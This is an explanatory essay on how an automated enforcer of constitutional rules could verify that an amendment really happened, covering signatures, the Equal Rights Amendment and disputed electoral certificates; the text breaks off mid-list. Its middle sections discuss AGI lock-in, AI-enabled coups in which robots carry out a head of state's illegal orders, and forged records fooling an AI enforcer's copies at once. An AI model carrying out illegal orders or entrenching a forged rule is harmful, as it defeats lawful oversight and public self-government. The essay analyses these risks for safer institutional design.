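# How an automated enforcer could verify that a legitimate amendment occurred

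## What an automated enforcer would need to establish

An automated enforcer is a system that applies founding rules, such as a constitution, a term limit or a company charter, and must also decide whether people have lawfully changed them. Suppose a country uses an AI enforcer to check who may stand for president. The constitution allows each president two terms. Parliament has 100 seats and can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote, which it must repeat after the next general election.

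Late in the president's second term, the enforcer receives a message containing the text of an amendment repealing the limit, a digital signature from the speaker's office, and a report that 70 members voted in favour both times. Nominations close in a month. The enforcer would breach the constitution by keeping the president off the ballot if parliament did repeal the limit, or by letting the president on if parliament did not.

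### The oracle problem

The constitution defines an amendment as two votes with an election between them and at least 67 members in favour each time, but the enforcer cannot see whether those votes took place. Suppose that 70 members voted for repeal in one country with this constitution, while in another 61 did and a clerk wrote down 70. The enforcer receives the same message in both countries. If it reasons only from the rules and the message, it must reach the same conclusion in both, however skilled it is at constitutional law, and that conclusion will be wrong in one of them.

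If drafters included a clause making the speaker's certificate conclusive, the enforcer would only have to check the certificate. But the certificate could still be false, and anyone who could produce one would be able to change the constitution.

A system that executes rules has difficulty learning facts about the world that it cannot observe itself. Computer scientists call this the oracle problem. The name comes from blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement, and from smart contracts, programs that run on blockchains and can move money when a condition holds. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, quotes the developer Mike Hearn, who pointed out in 2011 that Bitcoin's computers cannot measure arbitrary conditions and so need an "oracle", an outside source that reports them. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019)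 attributes the problem to digital systems in general, since there may be no way to determine whether the data someone enters reflects real events.

People face a version of this problem too. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a book on blockchains and government, compares oracles to sense organs and the oracle problem to the philosophical puzzle of how anyone knows the external world. But a human election official can walk over to parliament or call a member who was in the room, whereas an automated enforcer has only the channels its designers gave it.

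Blockchain developers have tried several fixes, and Caldarelli's history of them mostly describes the problems each one left unsolved. An early service called Oraclize attached a cryptographic proof that nobody had altered the data on its way from the source, but this didn't show that the source was right. Orisi took reports from several parties instead of one. Those parties could collude, and because they were anonymous, one person could pose as many of them. Truthcoin, proposed in 2014, was meant to make lying unprofitable, but it was still in development when Caldarelli wrote.

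Caldarelli thinks a more intelligent machine would help slightly, by spotting anomalies and comparing sources, but he calls the problem "epistemological" because a model's conclusions still depend on inputs it cannot verify. Anomaly detection is also poorly suited to this task because it learns what normal data looks like, and even a lawful repeal of an old term limit is abnormal.

### Four questions about one amendment

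The message in the example could mislead the enforcer at four points. Each example below passes the tests above it but fails the one it illustrates.

1. *Is the record genuine?* A hacker writes the certificate, and the speaker's office never issued it.
2. *Is the record accurate?* The speaker's office issued the certificate, which gives 70 votes in favour, but only 61 members voted that way.
3. *Was the procedure valid?* Seventy members did vote for repeal, twice, but with no general election in between.
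4. *Did the participants act freely?* Parliament held both votes correctly, and the night before each one police detained members' relatives.

Genuineness and accuracy are properties of the record, while validity and freedom are properties of the event and are harder for a machine to check. The speaker's office is an attester here, meaning a person, office or machine whose statement that something happened counts as evidence. An attester can certify a count but is poorly placed to certify that nobody threatened the people it counted, especially if it made the threats itself.

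Honest transmission does not guarantee accuracy either. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) makes this point for supply chains, where a trustworthy and well-programmed oracle can still pass on data that was wrong at the source. Conversely, a forged certificate does not show that no amendment took place, because a real vote can leave a missing or botched record, and a forger may imitate the certificate of a vote that did happen.

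The enforcer can make two kinds of error. False acceptance is recognizing an amendment that was not legitimately made, which could let the president run for a third term because of a fake repeal. False rejection is refusing to recognize a legitimate amendment, so the enforcer keeps applying a rule that the voters' representatives abolished. Which error does more harm depends on the rule and on how easily people can reverse the mistake. While the enforcer waits for more evidence, it is still enforcing the old rule. Nominations close in a month, so a longer wait would keep the president off the ballot even if the repeal was legitimate.

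Operators can measure the error rate of an oracle that delivers a steady stream of data. Caldarelli describes a prototype that wrongly rejected 4 per cent of good data, compared with 12 per cent for an older network. A constitution might change once in twenty years, so there would be almost no record of its enforcer's successes and failures to use in tuning it.

### Rules that could last for millions of years

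If courts can overrule an enforcer or engineers can switch it off, its mistakes need not last. The case for taking such mistakes much more seriously rests on an argument about stability in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It argues that, with AGI, it would be feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

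In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill restates the argument in terms of preserving a constitution. A dominant power would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI the means to do so, for instance by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Finally, it would reload the original version to check whether later ones had drifted as they learned. MacAskill compares this last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of having to ask the Supreme Court.

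Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information could be preserved and outside disruption resisted. They are less sure that designers could align the AI systems and keep them aligned, and they admit that they cannot exclude every source of drift. Their argument is about feasibility, and they say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

They also don't recommend freezing everything. Locking in bad values could be a catastrophe, though some stability may be necessary to protect things like basic rights. They think it could well be good if an institution held firm against everything but "a few endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting and moral reflection. They later add that even a regime nobody could overthrow might let its population change the system by voting.

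That exception is very important, but they do not work out how the institution would recognize a vote. The rest of the design makes this omission more serious. If nobody can edit the AI's goals, destroy all its copies or defeat its robots, anyone who wants to change the rules must either win a vote or make the enforcer accept a forged one. If the forgery succeeds, the copies, resets and robots will all protect the forged rule.

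The safeguards against drift offer little help here. Finnveden and colleagues suggest putting hard questions to many copies of the original system, giving each a different summary of the situation, and comparing the answers. This is a good defence against random faults. If each of three copies errs independently with probability *p*, a majority errs with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so a 1 per cent error rate falls to about 0.03 per cent. The formula holds only if the errors are independent, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge for their hardware methods. Copies that read the same forged certificate will all be wrong together, however many there are. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault or attacker defeats several apparently independent checks at once. The original system, when reloaded, also has no information about events since its creation, so somebody has to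 tell it about the vote.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI's help. In one scenario, a government buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, and the robots carry out some illegal orders. A natural remedy is to put the law first, and the paper recommends that AI systems follow the law. But a head of state who faces law-abiding robots has a strong reason to convince them, falsely, that the law has changed.

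Nearer-term systems would face the same problem. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explores ways to make AI obey the spirit of the law as well as its letter, and suggests that this could rest on recognizing the legitimacy of legal institutions and procedures. Such a system would still need to find out what those institutions had done and decide how much weight to give an unsupported claim of authority.

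### What a signature proves

The strongest evidence in the enforcer's message is the digital signature, which relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. The hash function HAVAL, for example, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string of 64 characters beginning b89c551c. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a string beginning 60983bb8. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency, lists two properties that an approved hash function should have. Nobody should be able to work backwards from a given hash to a text that produces it, and nobody should be able to find two texts with the same hash. Without the second property, a cheat could get the speaker's office to sign a harmless text and then attach the signature to a repeal with the same hash. A hash function can also become insecure as researchers find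 ways to break it, as they did with HAVAL in 2004.

A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, that lets anyone check which key approved an exact text. The secret, or private, key has a matching public key, which the signer can publish. In a toy version of RSA, one of the methods the standard approves, suppose the speaker's public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the hash of the repeal text is 4.

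- To sign, the speaker's office raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and takes the remainder after division by 33. The remainder is 16, and that is the signature.
- To check, the enforcer raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and takes the remainder after division by 33. The remainder is 4. It then hashes the text it received, gets 4 as well, and the two match.

If someone had altered the text on the way, its hash would have been a different number and the check would have failed. The toy example is easy to break because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long. Even so, NIST does not expect the methods in this standard to withstand a large quantum computer, which matters for an enforcer that is meant to outlast its builders.

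NIST's project page *Digital Signatures* says a match gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The first assurance holds only if the enforcer already knows whose key it is using. The standard therefore separates verifying a signature, which is the arithmetic above, from validating it, which also requires confidence about the key and its owner. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the arithmetic will work. According to Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, a verifier needs, among other things, the identity of the key's owner and proof that the owner holds the private key.

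A certificate usually identifies the key's owner. In it, a certification authority signs a statement that the key belongs to a particular office. The enforcer then needs a reason to trust the authority's key, and this chain of proof has to end at a trust anchor, which is a key, register or office that a verifier trusts without further proof.

Even when the anchor is sound, a valid signature does not prove who signed or when. A thief who copies the speaker's private key can produce signatures that no test can tell from the speaker's own. The date in a signed message may also be false, so a speaker who has lost office could backdate a repeal. NIST (2009) warned that a stated signing time proves nothing unless the verifier can trust its source. A trusted timestamping service can help. The enforcer can also require the signer to include a fresh number it supplies, which shows that the signing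 came after the request.

The signed statement can also be untrue. Caldarelli notes that MIT's signature on a blockchain diploma shows that MIT issued it, not that its contents are correct, but he finds the idea of a renowned university uploading a fake diploma laughable. He is surely right about diplomas, because the university has little to gain from a lie and a reputation to lose. A term limit is different because the president's allies may run the offices that hold the keys, and the lie would keep them and the president in power. A valid signature is therefore good evidence that the record is genuine, but weak evidence on the later of the four questions.

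An enforcer could use an official register of laws as its trust anchor, and software can already read some registers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal architecture for AI agents that would look up the law in force at the moment of each act. Software can query Australia's federal register for the law in force on any given date. Singapore's statutes website shows past versions of its laws but has no published interface for software, and the authoritative text is in the Government Gazette. Blycha and colleagues note that most registers give no machine-readable notice when an amendment is made, and the amended text can appear after the amendment has taken effect. Until the text appears, an enforcer that relied on the register would falsely reject the amendment, even though no one had acted dishonestly.

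## The Equal Rights Amendment: a disputed count of ratifications

The Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) is a proposed amendment to the US Constitution that would bar the federal government and the states from denying equal rights on account of sex. It needs the approval of 38 states. Its supporters count 38 and say it is already part of the Constitution, while courts and government lawyers have so far treated it as a proposal that failed decades ago. Both sides work from the same list of state votes, so an enforcer that knew how every state legislature had voted would still have to decide which votes count.

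### The votes, 1972 to 2020

Under Article V of the Constitution, Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of both Houses. The amendment becomes part of the Constitution when three-fourths of the states ratify it, through their legislatures or special conventions, whichever Congress chooses. The House passed the ERA in October 1971 and the Senate on 22 March 1972. Congress chose the legislatures and gave them seven years to ratify. It put both instructions in the proposing clause, which introduces the amendment, not in the amendment itself.

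The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, reviewed the history in *Ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment* (2020). It counted 22 states that ratified in 1972 and another 13 that had done so by the end of 1977, for a total of 35. But Nebraska voted to rescind its ratification in 1973, Tennessee in 1974, Idaho in 1977 and Kentucky in 1978.

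As the deadline approached, Congress extended it to 30 June 1982. Congress had never before changed the terms of an amendment already before the states. It passed the extension by simple majorities, 233 to 189 in the House and 60 to 36 in the Senate, although it had adopted the original deadline by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In 1979 South Dakota resolved to withdraw its ratification if the amendment was not ratified within the original seven years.

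In 1981, a federal district court ruled in *Idaho v. Freeman* that Congress could not extend the deadline and that states could rescind. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, but the extended deadline passed before the Court heard argument, and no more states had ratified by then. The Court vacated the ruling as moot, so the case left no binding answer on extension or rescission.

Some supporters kept campaigning. Marshall (2026), in *EQUAL MEANS EQUAL Appeals Federal Court Ruling in Landmark Constitutional Equality Case*, traces their "Three-State Strategy" to 1992. They aimed to keep the 35 old ratifications and find three new ones. Nevada ratified in 2017, Illinois in 2018 and Virginia in January 2020.

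### One list of votes, four results

To count these votes, an enforcer with an authentic record of all of them would still have to determine whether the deadline is binding and whether a state can take back its ratification.

| Is the deadline binding? | Can a state rescind? | Calculation | Count | Against the 38 required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 35 − 5 | 30 | 8 short |
| Yes | No | 35 | 35 | 3 short |
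| No | Yes | 38 − 5 | 33 | 5 short |
| No | No | 38 | 38 | Adopted |

The enforcer would get the same count with either the 1979 or the 1982 deadline, because no state ratified between them. South Dakota's conditional withdrawal is harder to classify than the other four rescissions, but not counting it as a rescission only raises the totals from 30 to 31 and from 33 to 34. The one combination that produces an adopted amendment has exactly the 38 ratifications required, so if a court upheld just one of the five rescissions, the count would fall to 37.

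The evidence of how the states voted is unusually good. Nobody claims that a clerk invented a ratification, that legislators voted under threat, or that one state sent rival certificates. Illinois and Nevada went to court to have the amendment recognized, and Alabama, Louisiana, Nebraska, South Dakota and Tennessee joined the case to oppose them. The states disputed the legal effect of the votes, so better signatures or more witnesses would not have settled the case. An enforcer could assign probabilities to the four rows, but these would be forecasts of how judges will read Article V. Anyone who could choose the counting rule could corrupt the result without forging a vote.

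### The arguments over deadlines and rescission

The case for a binding deadline starts with *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921). A prisoner held under the Prohibition laws argued that the Eighteenth Amendment was void because Congress had given the states seven years to ratify it. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that proposal and ratification are steps in a single endeavour, so ratifications should be close enough together to reflect what people want at about the same time. It held that Congress could set the period as part of its power to choose the "mode of ratification".

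Supporters of the ERA reply that "mode" means legislatures or conventions and has nothing to do with time. They add that several state constitutions of the founding era set deadlines for amendments, so the drafters of Article V probably left them out on purpose. They also distinguish the ERA's deadline, which was only in the proposing clause, from the Eighteenth Amendment's, which the states ratified as part of the amendment itself.

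In the ERA's case, the location argument looks weak. From 1960 onwards, Congress had put deadlines in the proposing clause to keep the Constitution free of provisions that would be useless once an amendment passed. The choice between legislatures and conventions has always been in that clause too, and nobody thinks it is optional. The states also knew about the deadline. The Office of Legal Counsel found that 25 of the first 35 legislatures voted on measures that included the whole congressional resolution, and five more repeated the deadline in some other way. The argument about the word "mode" is stronger. The federal appeals court in Washington called it "not without force", but thought *Dillon* was an obstacle to it.

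Whether a state can rescind its ratification is less settled. The judge in *Idaho v. Freeman* reasoned from *Dillon* that if ratification is meant to show a present consensus, a legislature should be free to change its position until three-fourths of the states agree. The Office of Legal Counsel had concluded the opposite in 1977, and in 2020 it declined to revisit the question because it considered the amendment already expired under the deadline. In 1979, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor and a supporter of the ERA, called rescission the most debatable issue.

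The two questions are connected. A judge who thinks Article V requires a present consensus has a reason to enforce deadlines and to allow rescission, while one who sees ratification as irreversible has less reason to do either. But some have defended the positions in the middle rows of the table. In 1977 the government held that Congress could set a deadline and extend one that had not yet expired, and that states could not rescind.

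### Officials and courts since 2020

On 6 January 2020, shortly before Virginia's vote, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the ERA had expired and that Congress could not revive it. Under a new administration, the Office's *Effect of 2020 OLC Opinion on Possible Congressional Action* (2022) described the questions about Congress's power to change a deadline as "closer and more difficult" than the earlier opinion had suggested. It left the ERA's status to the courts and Congress.

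Nevada, Illinois and Virginia had by then sued the Archivist of the United States, who publishes new amendments, and a district court had dismissed their case in 2021. Illinois and Nevada appealed and lost in *Illinois v. Ferriero* (2023). The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Refuses to Order Archivist to Certify Ratification* reproduces much of the opinion. The states wanted a writ of mandamus, an order compelling an official to do a duty, which required them to show a "clear and indisputable" right to it. The judges found that they had not shown this, and did not need to decide whether the deadline was valid. Free Speech For People (2023), an advocacy group, correctly told President Biden that the court had declined to order certification but had not forbidden it.

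The Archivist, Colleen Shogan, still refused to certify. In the National Archives' *Statement on the Equal Rights Amendment Ratification Process* (2024), issued on 17 December, she and the deputy archivist wrote that both the district and appeals courts had affirmed the deadlines as valid. That overstates what the appeals court held in *Ferriero*, so an enforcer that relied on the certifying office's press release would have had a slightly wrong account of the law.

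On 17 January 2025, three days before leaving office, Biden declared that the ERA had met every requirement and belonged in the Constitution. Bomboy (2026) notes in *Lawsuits argue Equal Rights Amendment is valid constitutional amendment* that Biden did not ask the Archivist to certify it. Article V gives the president no part in ratification, so the declaration had no obvious legal force. An enforcer that accepted a president's declaration as proof would have added the ERA to the Constitution that day, unlike one that waited for the Archivist to certify it.

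Two challenges to the male-only military draft register then brought the question back to court. The Ninth Circuit's *Valame v. Trump* (2025) rejected the first, explaining in one sentence that the states had missed the 1982 deadline and the Archivist had not published or certified the amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026, according to the docket in *Vikram Valame, Petitioner v. Donald J. Trump* (2026), but such a refusal is not a ruling on the merits.

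The second challenge came from Equal Means Equal, a campaign group. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Means Equal v. Trump* shows that a judge in Massachusetts dismissed the ERA claim at a hearing in March 2026 and the rest of the case in April. On appeal, Equal Means Equal (2026) contends that the deadline is invalid and that states cannot rescind, the position in the bottom row of the table. The group filed its opening brief on 3 August, and the appeal is the ERA's main open route in the courts. Certification also looks unlikely. According to the ERA Coalition, which campaigns for the amendment, Bradford Wilson told senators in June that he would not certify it if they confirmed him as Archivist, and they confirmed him on 7 August.

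### Should the Archivist's certificate settle the matter?

A federal statute requires the Archivist to publish an amendment "forthwith" after receiving official notice that the states have adopted it "according to the provisions of the Constitution". The Archivist must include a certificate that names the ratifying states and declares the amendment valid. The Secretary of State had this duty until 1951, and the Administrator of General Services had it until 1984.

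The National Archives describes the Archivist's role as ministerial, meaning that the Archivist carries out a duty without discretion. The ERA Coalition also regards the job as clerical, and concludes that an Archivist who has 38 notices must publish the amendment. But the certificate has to declare that the amendment "has become valid", and the Archivist cannot establish that by counting notices. The judges in *Ferriero* thought one could reasonably read the statute as letting the Archivist consider whether ratifications arrived too late.

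A drafter might prefer to make the certificate conclusive. The enforcer would then have one dated and signed document to check, and everyone would know when the law had changed. This has some precedent. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), a challenge to the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote, the Supreme Court treated a state's authenticated notice of ratification as conclusive, much as courts often defer to a properly signed bill. In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), four justices would have gone further and treated as final any proclamation by Congress that the states had ratified an amendment.

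*Dillon* supports the opposite view. The Court held that the states completed the Eighteenth Amendment on the day the thirty-sixth of them ratified it, even though the official proclamation came thirteen days later. On this view, a certificate is evidence of a change that has already happened. An enforcer that waited for it would apply the old rule for a few days too long in an ordinary case, and forever if the official wrongly refused to issue it. The district court that dismissed the states' suit in 2021 also thought that the Archivist's certification had no legal effect. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless mentioned that the Equal Rights Amendment had not been certified, without indicating whether that alone would have defeated the claim.

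*Coleman* also shows the risks of leaving the decision until last. Kansas had ratified an amendment on child labour in 1937, thirteen years after Congress proposed it without a deadline. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that once three-fourths of the states had ratified, Congress should decide whether they had acted within a reasonable time. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that legislatures would then vote without knowing whether the proposal was still pending. Congress could also use this power to block amendments that a convention had proposed against its wishes, although the framers included the convention route to get around an obstructive Congress.

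A conclusive certificate would also give people a reason to seek control of the office that issues it. The president nominates the Archivist, and the Archivist follows legal advice from the president's own Justice Department, which has changed its position on the ERA more than once. The litigation produced a modest safeguard, a court stipulation cited by the National Archives. If the Justice Department announces that the Archivist may certify the ERA, the Archivist must wait 45 days before doing so. Such a delay gives opponents time to go to court before the certificate exists.

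The best compromise is probably a certificate that is conclusive on the facts, such as which legislatures voted, on what text and when, but open to challenge on whether those votes met the requirements for an amendment. This roughly matches the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of the case law, in which courts accept a state's word that it ratified but have several times decided for themselves whether Article V's requirements were met. For the ERA, the certificate would list 38 ratifications and five rescissions with their dates, and a court would choose between the rows of the table.

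### Three amendments that a strict enforcer might have rejected

In 1868 Secretary of State William Seward issued something close to a split certificate for the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. Ohio and New Jersey had ratified the amendment and later tried to withdraw, and Seward's certificate declared it valid if those two ratifications remained in force. Both houses of Congress responded with a resolution declaring the amendment part of the Constitution, and a week later Seward issued a second certificate without the condition.

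Seward's first certificate was good evidence because he gave the facts and identified the legal question they left open. Congress's answer to that question is harder to turn into a general rule. Congress had played no official part in confirming the first thirteen amendments, and no later amendment has depended on its approval. An enforcer that gave effect to rescissions would not have counted Ohio and New Jersey. One that required free consent would have had trouble counting Georgia, since Congress made ratification a condition of the state regaining representation after the Civil War. Yet an enforcer that rejected the Fourteenth Amendment would have been at odds with every American court for a century and a half.

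Congress proposed the Sixteenth Amendment in 1909 to allow a federal income tax. States ratified versions that differed slightly from the wording Congress had sent them, and the federal government still accepted the ratifications. An automated enforcer that required matching hashes would have rejected them, because changing a single capital letter produces a different hash.

Each legislature could avoid this by approving a numbered official text instead of retyping it. But that wouldn't settle which words belong to the official text. Most of the early ERA ratifications reproduced the deadline, and a few did not. An enforcer that compared only the amendment's sections would treat these ratifications as identical, while one that compared the whole resolution would find that they differ on the deadline, the point in dispute.

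The difficulty with the Twenty-Seventh Amendment was the gap of about 203 years between its proposal and its ratification. The amendment delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election. Congress proposed it in 1789 with no deadline. Murrill's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 1* records that six states had ratified it by the end of 1791 and that Ohio did so in 1873 to protest against a pay rise. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a student at the University of Texas, argued in a term paper that the states could still adopt it. The instructor gave the paper a C and reportedly called the amendment a "dead letter", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 4*. Watson began a campaign, and more than 30 legislatures ratified the amendment over the following decade.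 The last state needed ratified it on 7 May 1992, and the Archivist certified the result eleven days later.

An enforcer relying on Supreme Court opinions would have had good grounds to agree with the instructor. In *Dillon* the Court had mentioned this proposal and called the idea that it was still pending "quite untenable". The Justice Department's *Congressional Pay Amendment* (1992) dismissed the remark as dictum, meaning a comment on a question the Court did not have to decide. It also argued that the framers would have written in a time limit if they had wanted one, because the Constitution gives exact periods for elections, vetoes and the census, and Article V itself contains a date, 1808.

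The Twenty-Seventh Amendment encouraged supporters of the ERA because its ratification took 203 years, far longer than the 48 at issue for the ERA. But Congress attached no deadline to it in 1789, and the Archivist had received no rescissions by 1992. It therefore shows that old ratifications can remain valid when there is no deadline or rescission. It doesn't settle whether the ERA's deadline was binding or whether states could rescind their ratifications.

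### What a drafter would have to specify

Article V is about 140 words long and gives no direct answer to most of the questions above. Anyone writing an amendment rule for a machine to apply would need to answer at least these in advance:

- **Expiry.** The rule should specify whether a proposal lapses, on what date, and whether anyone can move that date. If extensions are allowed, it should fix the majority required and settle whether an extension can revive a proposal that has already lapsed. Campaigners still want Congress to declare the ERA valid regardless of its time limit, so an enforcer needs to know whether such a resolution would count.
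- **Changes of mind.** A legislature might be free to rescind until the required number is reached and bound after that. The rule should also cover conditional withdrawals like South Dakota's, and ratification after an earlier rejection. Senator Buckalew complained in 1869 that rejections "amount to nothing", because a state could always ratify decades later.
- **Text.** The drafter should identify the official version, including any deadline or other condition attached to it, and decide who judges whether a variation matters.
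- **Certification.** The certifier needs a fixed time in which to issue the certificate or refuse with reasons, and someone else needs the power to overrule a refusal. The rule should also list the facts on which the certificate is conclusive.
- **Effect.** The new rule could apply from the last ratification, from certification or after a delay. The ERA's own text delays it for two years after ratification, so an enforcer that accepted Virginia's vote as the thirty-eighth would have begun applying it in January 2022.

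The timing of these choices matters as much as their content. By 2020, everyone in the ERA dispute could see which answer would help their side, which made any new ruling look partisan. A drafter who sets the rule before the first vote on any amendment can choose one that both sides might accept.

No list will cover every question, so the drafter has to name a body to settle the ones left open. When government lawyers considered extending the ERA's deadline in 1977, they also had to work out whether a simple majority was enough and whether the president had to sign, and the Constitution answered neither question. The enforcer must be able to authenticate the named body's rulings and avoid reading more into them than was decided. After *Ferriero*, for example, it would have to recognize that the court had refused to order certification but had not decided that the amendment had failed.

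## Rival electoral certificates and Venezuela's gold: choosing between claimants

Everyone in the ERA dispute agreed on who could speak for each state. An enforcer might instead receive opposite certificates from two people who both claimed to be the speaker of parliament. The US Congress has received conflicting electoral certificates from the same state after several presidential elections, and the Bank of England received opposite instructions from two boards that each claimed to run Venezuela's central bank.

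### Twenty disputed votes in 1876

Each US state appoints electors, who vote for president in their own state in December, and Congress counts their votes from the certificates it receives. In the 1876 election, a candidate needed 185 electoral votes to win. Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, had 184 undisputed votes, and Rutherford Hayes, the Republican, had 165. The other 20 were in dispute because Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and Oregon had sent conflicting certificates.

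Florida's canvassing board threw out about 2,000 votes, giving Hayes a lead of 924 (Bomboy 2021, *Looking Back*). The governor certified Hayes's electors, and the Democrats sent a rival certificate signed by the state attorney general. A new governor then took office and in January 1877 certified Tilden's electors, relying on a new state law and a court judgment. Congress now had conflicting certificates from two successive governors. In Louisiana, two men claimed to be governor at the same time. William Kellogg certified Hayes's electors, including himself, while John McEnery certified Tilden's.

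The Constitution did not specify who should choose between certificates, so Congress created an Electoral Commission of five senators, five representatives and five Supreme Court justices. Under its founding statute, reprinted in *Proceedings of the Commission*, the commission decided by majority vote, and its decisions stood unless both houses separately voted to overturn them.

The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 3* sets out the rulings. In Florida the Commission accepted the certificate from the governor who was in office when the electors voted. It refused to consider evidence outside the official papers, or anything the state's courts, legislature or governor had done since that day. In Louisiana it would not hear evidence that the official count was "not in accordance with the truth and the fact". Objectors in South Carolina complained that soldiers near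 the polls had prevented a free election, but the Commission said it had no power to inquire into the circumstances of the vote. It therefore examined who had issued each record and whether that person had authority to issue it, but not whether the count was accurate or the election was free.

Oregon tested this approach. Hayes had clearly won the state, but one of his electors, John Watts, was a postmaster, and the Constitution bars federal officeholders from serving as electors. The governor instead certified a Democrat who had received about a thousand fewer votes. Here the Commission overruled the governor. State law gave the job of counting to the secretary of state, whose sealed statement, included in the official papers, showed that Watts had won. Watts had also resigned as both postmaster and elector, and the other electors had reappointed him as an elector.

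These rulings are consistent if the rule is to follow whichever body state law puts in charge of the count. But other rules that sound just as neutral would have given different results.

| Rule applied in all four states | Hayes | Tilden |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the body in charge of the count | 185 | 184 |
| Follow the governor in office when the electors voted | 184 | 185 |
| Reject all 20 disputed votes | 165 | 184 |

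The Commission chose the only one of these rules that elected Hayes, and it split 8 to 7 along party lines on the decisive votes. Its legal reasoning was respectable, but nobody had settled on the rule before knowing who would become president under it.

The Commission's members also became targets. The parties had expected the last seat to go to Justice David Davis, an independent. As the bill was passing Congress, the Illinois legislature elected Davis to the US Senate. According to HarpWeek's *Possible Solutions*, Illinois Democrats saw the Senate seat as an inducement for him to favour Tilden. Davis declined to serve on the Commission, and Joseph Bradley, a Republican, took the place instead and voted for Hayes every time. The plan backfired, but the Democrats were right that one person's vote could decide the presidency.

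### Hawaii in 1960 and seven states in 2020

In 1887 Congress passed a law for choosing between competing electoral returns, which generally favoured the one certified by the state's executive. Hawaii's 1960 presidential election showed that an executive can certify two different results in good faith. AlterNet's *This GOP defense for Trump’s alternate electors was debunked 60 years ago* (2022) quotes a Politico report on the dispute. The first count put Richard Nixon ahead of John F. Kennedy by 140 votes, and the governor certified Nixon's electors. A recount was still under way on 19 December, the day the electors had to vote. Nixon's three electors voted at an official ceremony, and Kennedy's three met nearby and signed certificates as though Kennedy had won.

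The recount put Kennedy ahead 92,410 to 92,295, and a court entered judgment for his electors on 30 December. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Deschler’s Precedents* reproduces the new certificate that the governor issued on 4 January 1961. Two days later Nixon, presiding as vice president, had Congress count Kennedy's electors, and nobody objected. Point of Order's *What the 1960 Hawaii Presidential Election Meant for Bush v. Gore* (2016) notes that the governor was a Republican, so he and Nixon acted against their party's interest. That made their word more credible, though neither man was giving up much because Kennedy had already won the presidency without Hawaii.

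An enforcer that followed the Commission's Florida ruling would have rejected Hawaii's final certificate, because the court judgment and the certificate both came after the electors had voted. One that always accepted the latest certificate from a governor would have reached the right result for Hawaii, but in 1877 it would have let Florida's new governor reverse the presidential election. The enforcer needs a rule for when, and for what reasons, a later certificate can replace an earlier one.

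In 2020 the unofficial certificates had much weaker support. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Fake Electors and the “The President of the Senate Strategy”*, a chapter of the House committee report on the attack on the Capitol, recounts how Donald Trump's supporters met on 14 December in seven states he had lost and signed certificates for him. Officials in all seven had already certified Joe Biden's victory, and no court had reversed the results. In several states the signers called themselves the "duly elected and qualified" electors, according to Just Security's *Comprehensive Timeline on False Electors Scheme in 2020 Presidential Election*.

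Politico found the document that Kennedy's Hawaii electors signed in 1960 "remarkably similar" to the false certificates of 2020. A machine that read only the documents could hardly have told them apart. But the circumstances differed, because Hawaii had a margin of 140 votes and an official recount in progress. The Election Law Blog notes that some legal challenges were also pending in 2020, but considers them less serious than Hawaii's recount.

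Kenneth Chesebro, a lawyer advising the Trump campaign, at first suggested that Trump's Wisconsin electors cast contingent votes in case a court later ruled for them. By 13 December he was arguing that the vice president could set aside Biden's votes from each of these states simply "because there are two slates of votes". This argument did not require anyone to believe the Trump certificates. If an enforcer suspended judgment whenever it received conflicting records, anyone could halt it in the same way by sending a second record. It should first check each claimant's credentials and treat the records as conflicting only if both claimants pass.

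### The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022

Congress responded in 2022 with the *Electoral Count Reform Act*, which replaced much of the 1887 law. Its method has four steps.

1. One official in each state certifies the electors. The state's executive must issue the certificate at least six days before the electors meet, under laws the state enacted before election day. A summary from Senator Collins's office, *One Pager on Electoral Count Reform Act*, explains that Congress cannot accept a slate from any other official.
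2. The certificate has to name the electors and give the vote count. It must also bear the state's seal and at least one security feature, chosen by the state, that lets others verify its authenticity.
3. A presidential or vice-presidential candidate can challenge the issuing or sending of the certificate in a special federal court. NTFEC's *Electoral Count Reform Act* (2024), a briefing by the National Task Force on Election Crises, describes a panel of two appeals court judges and one district judge. The loser can appeal directly to the Supreme Court.
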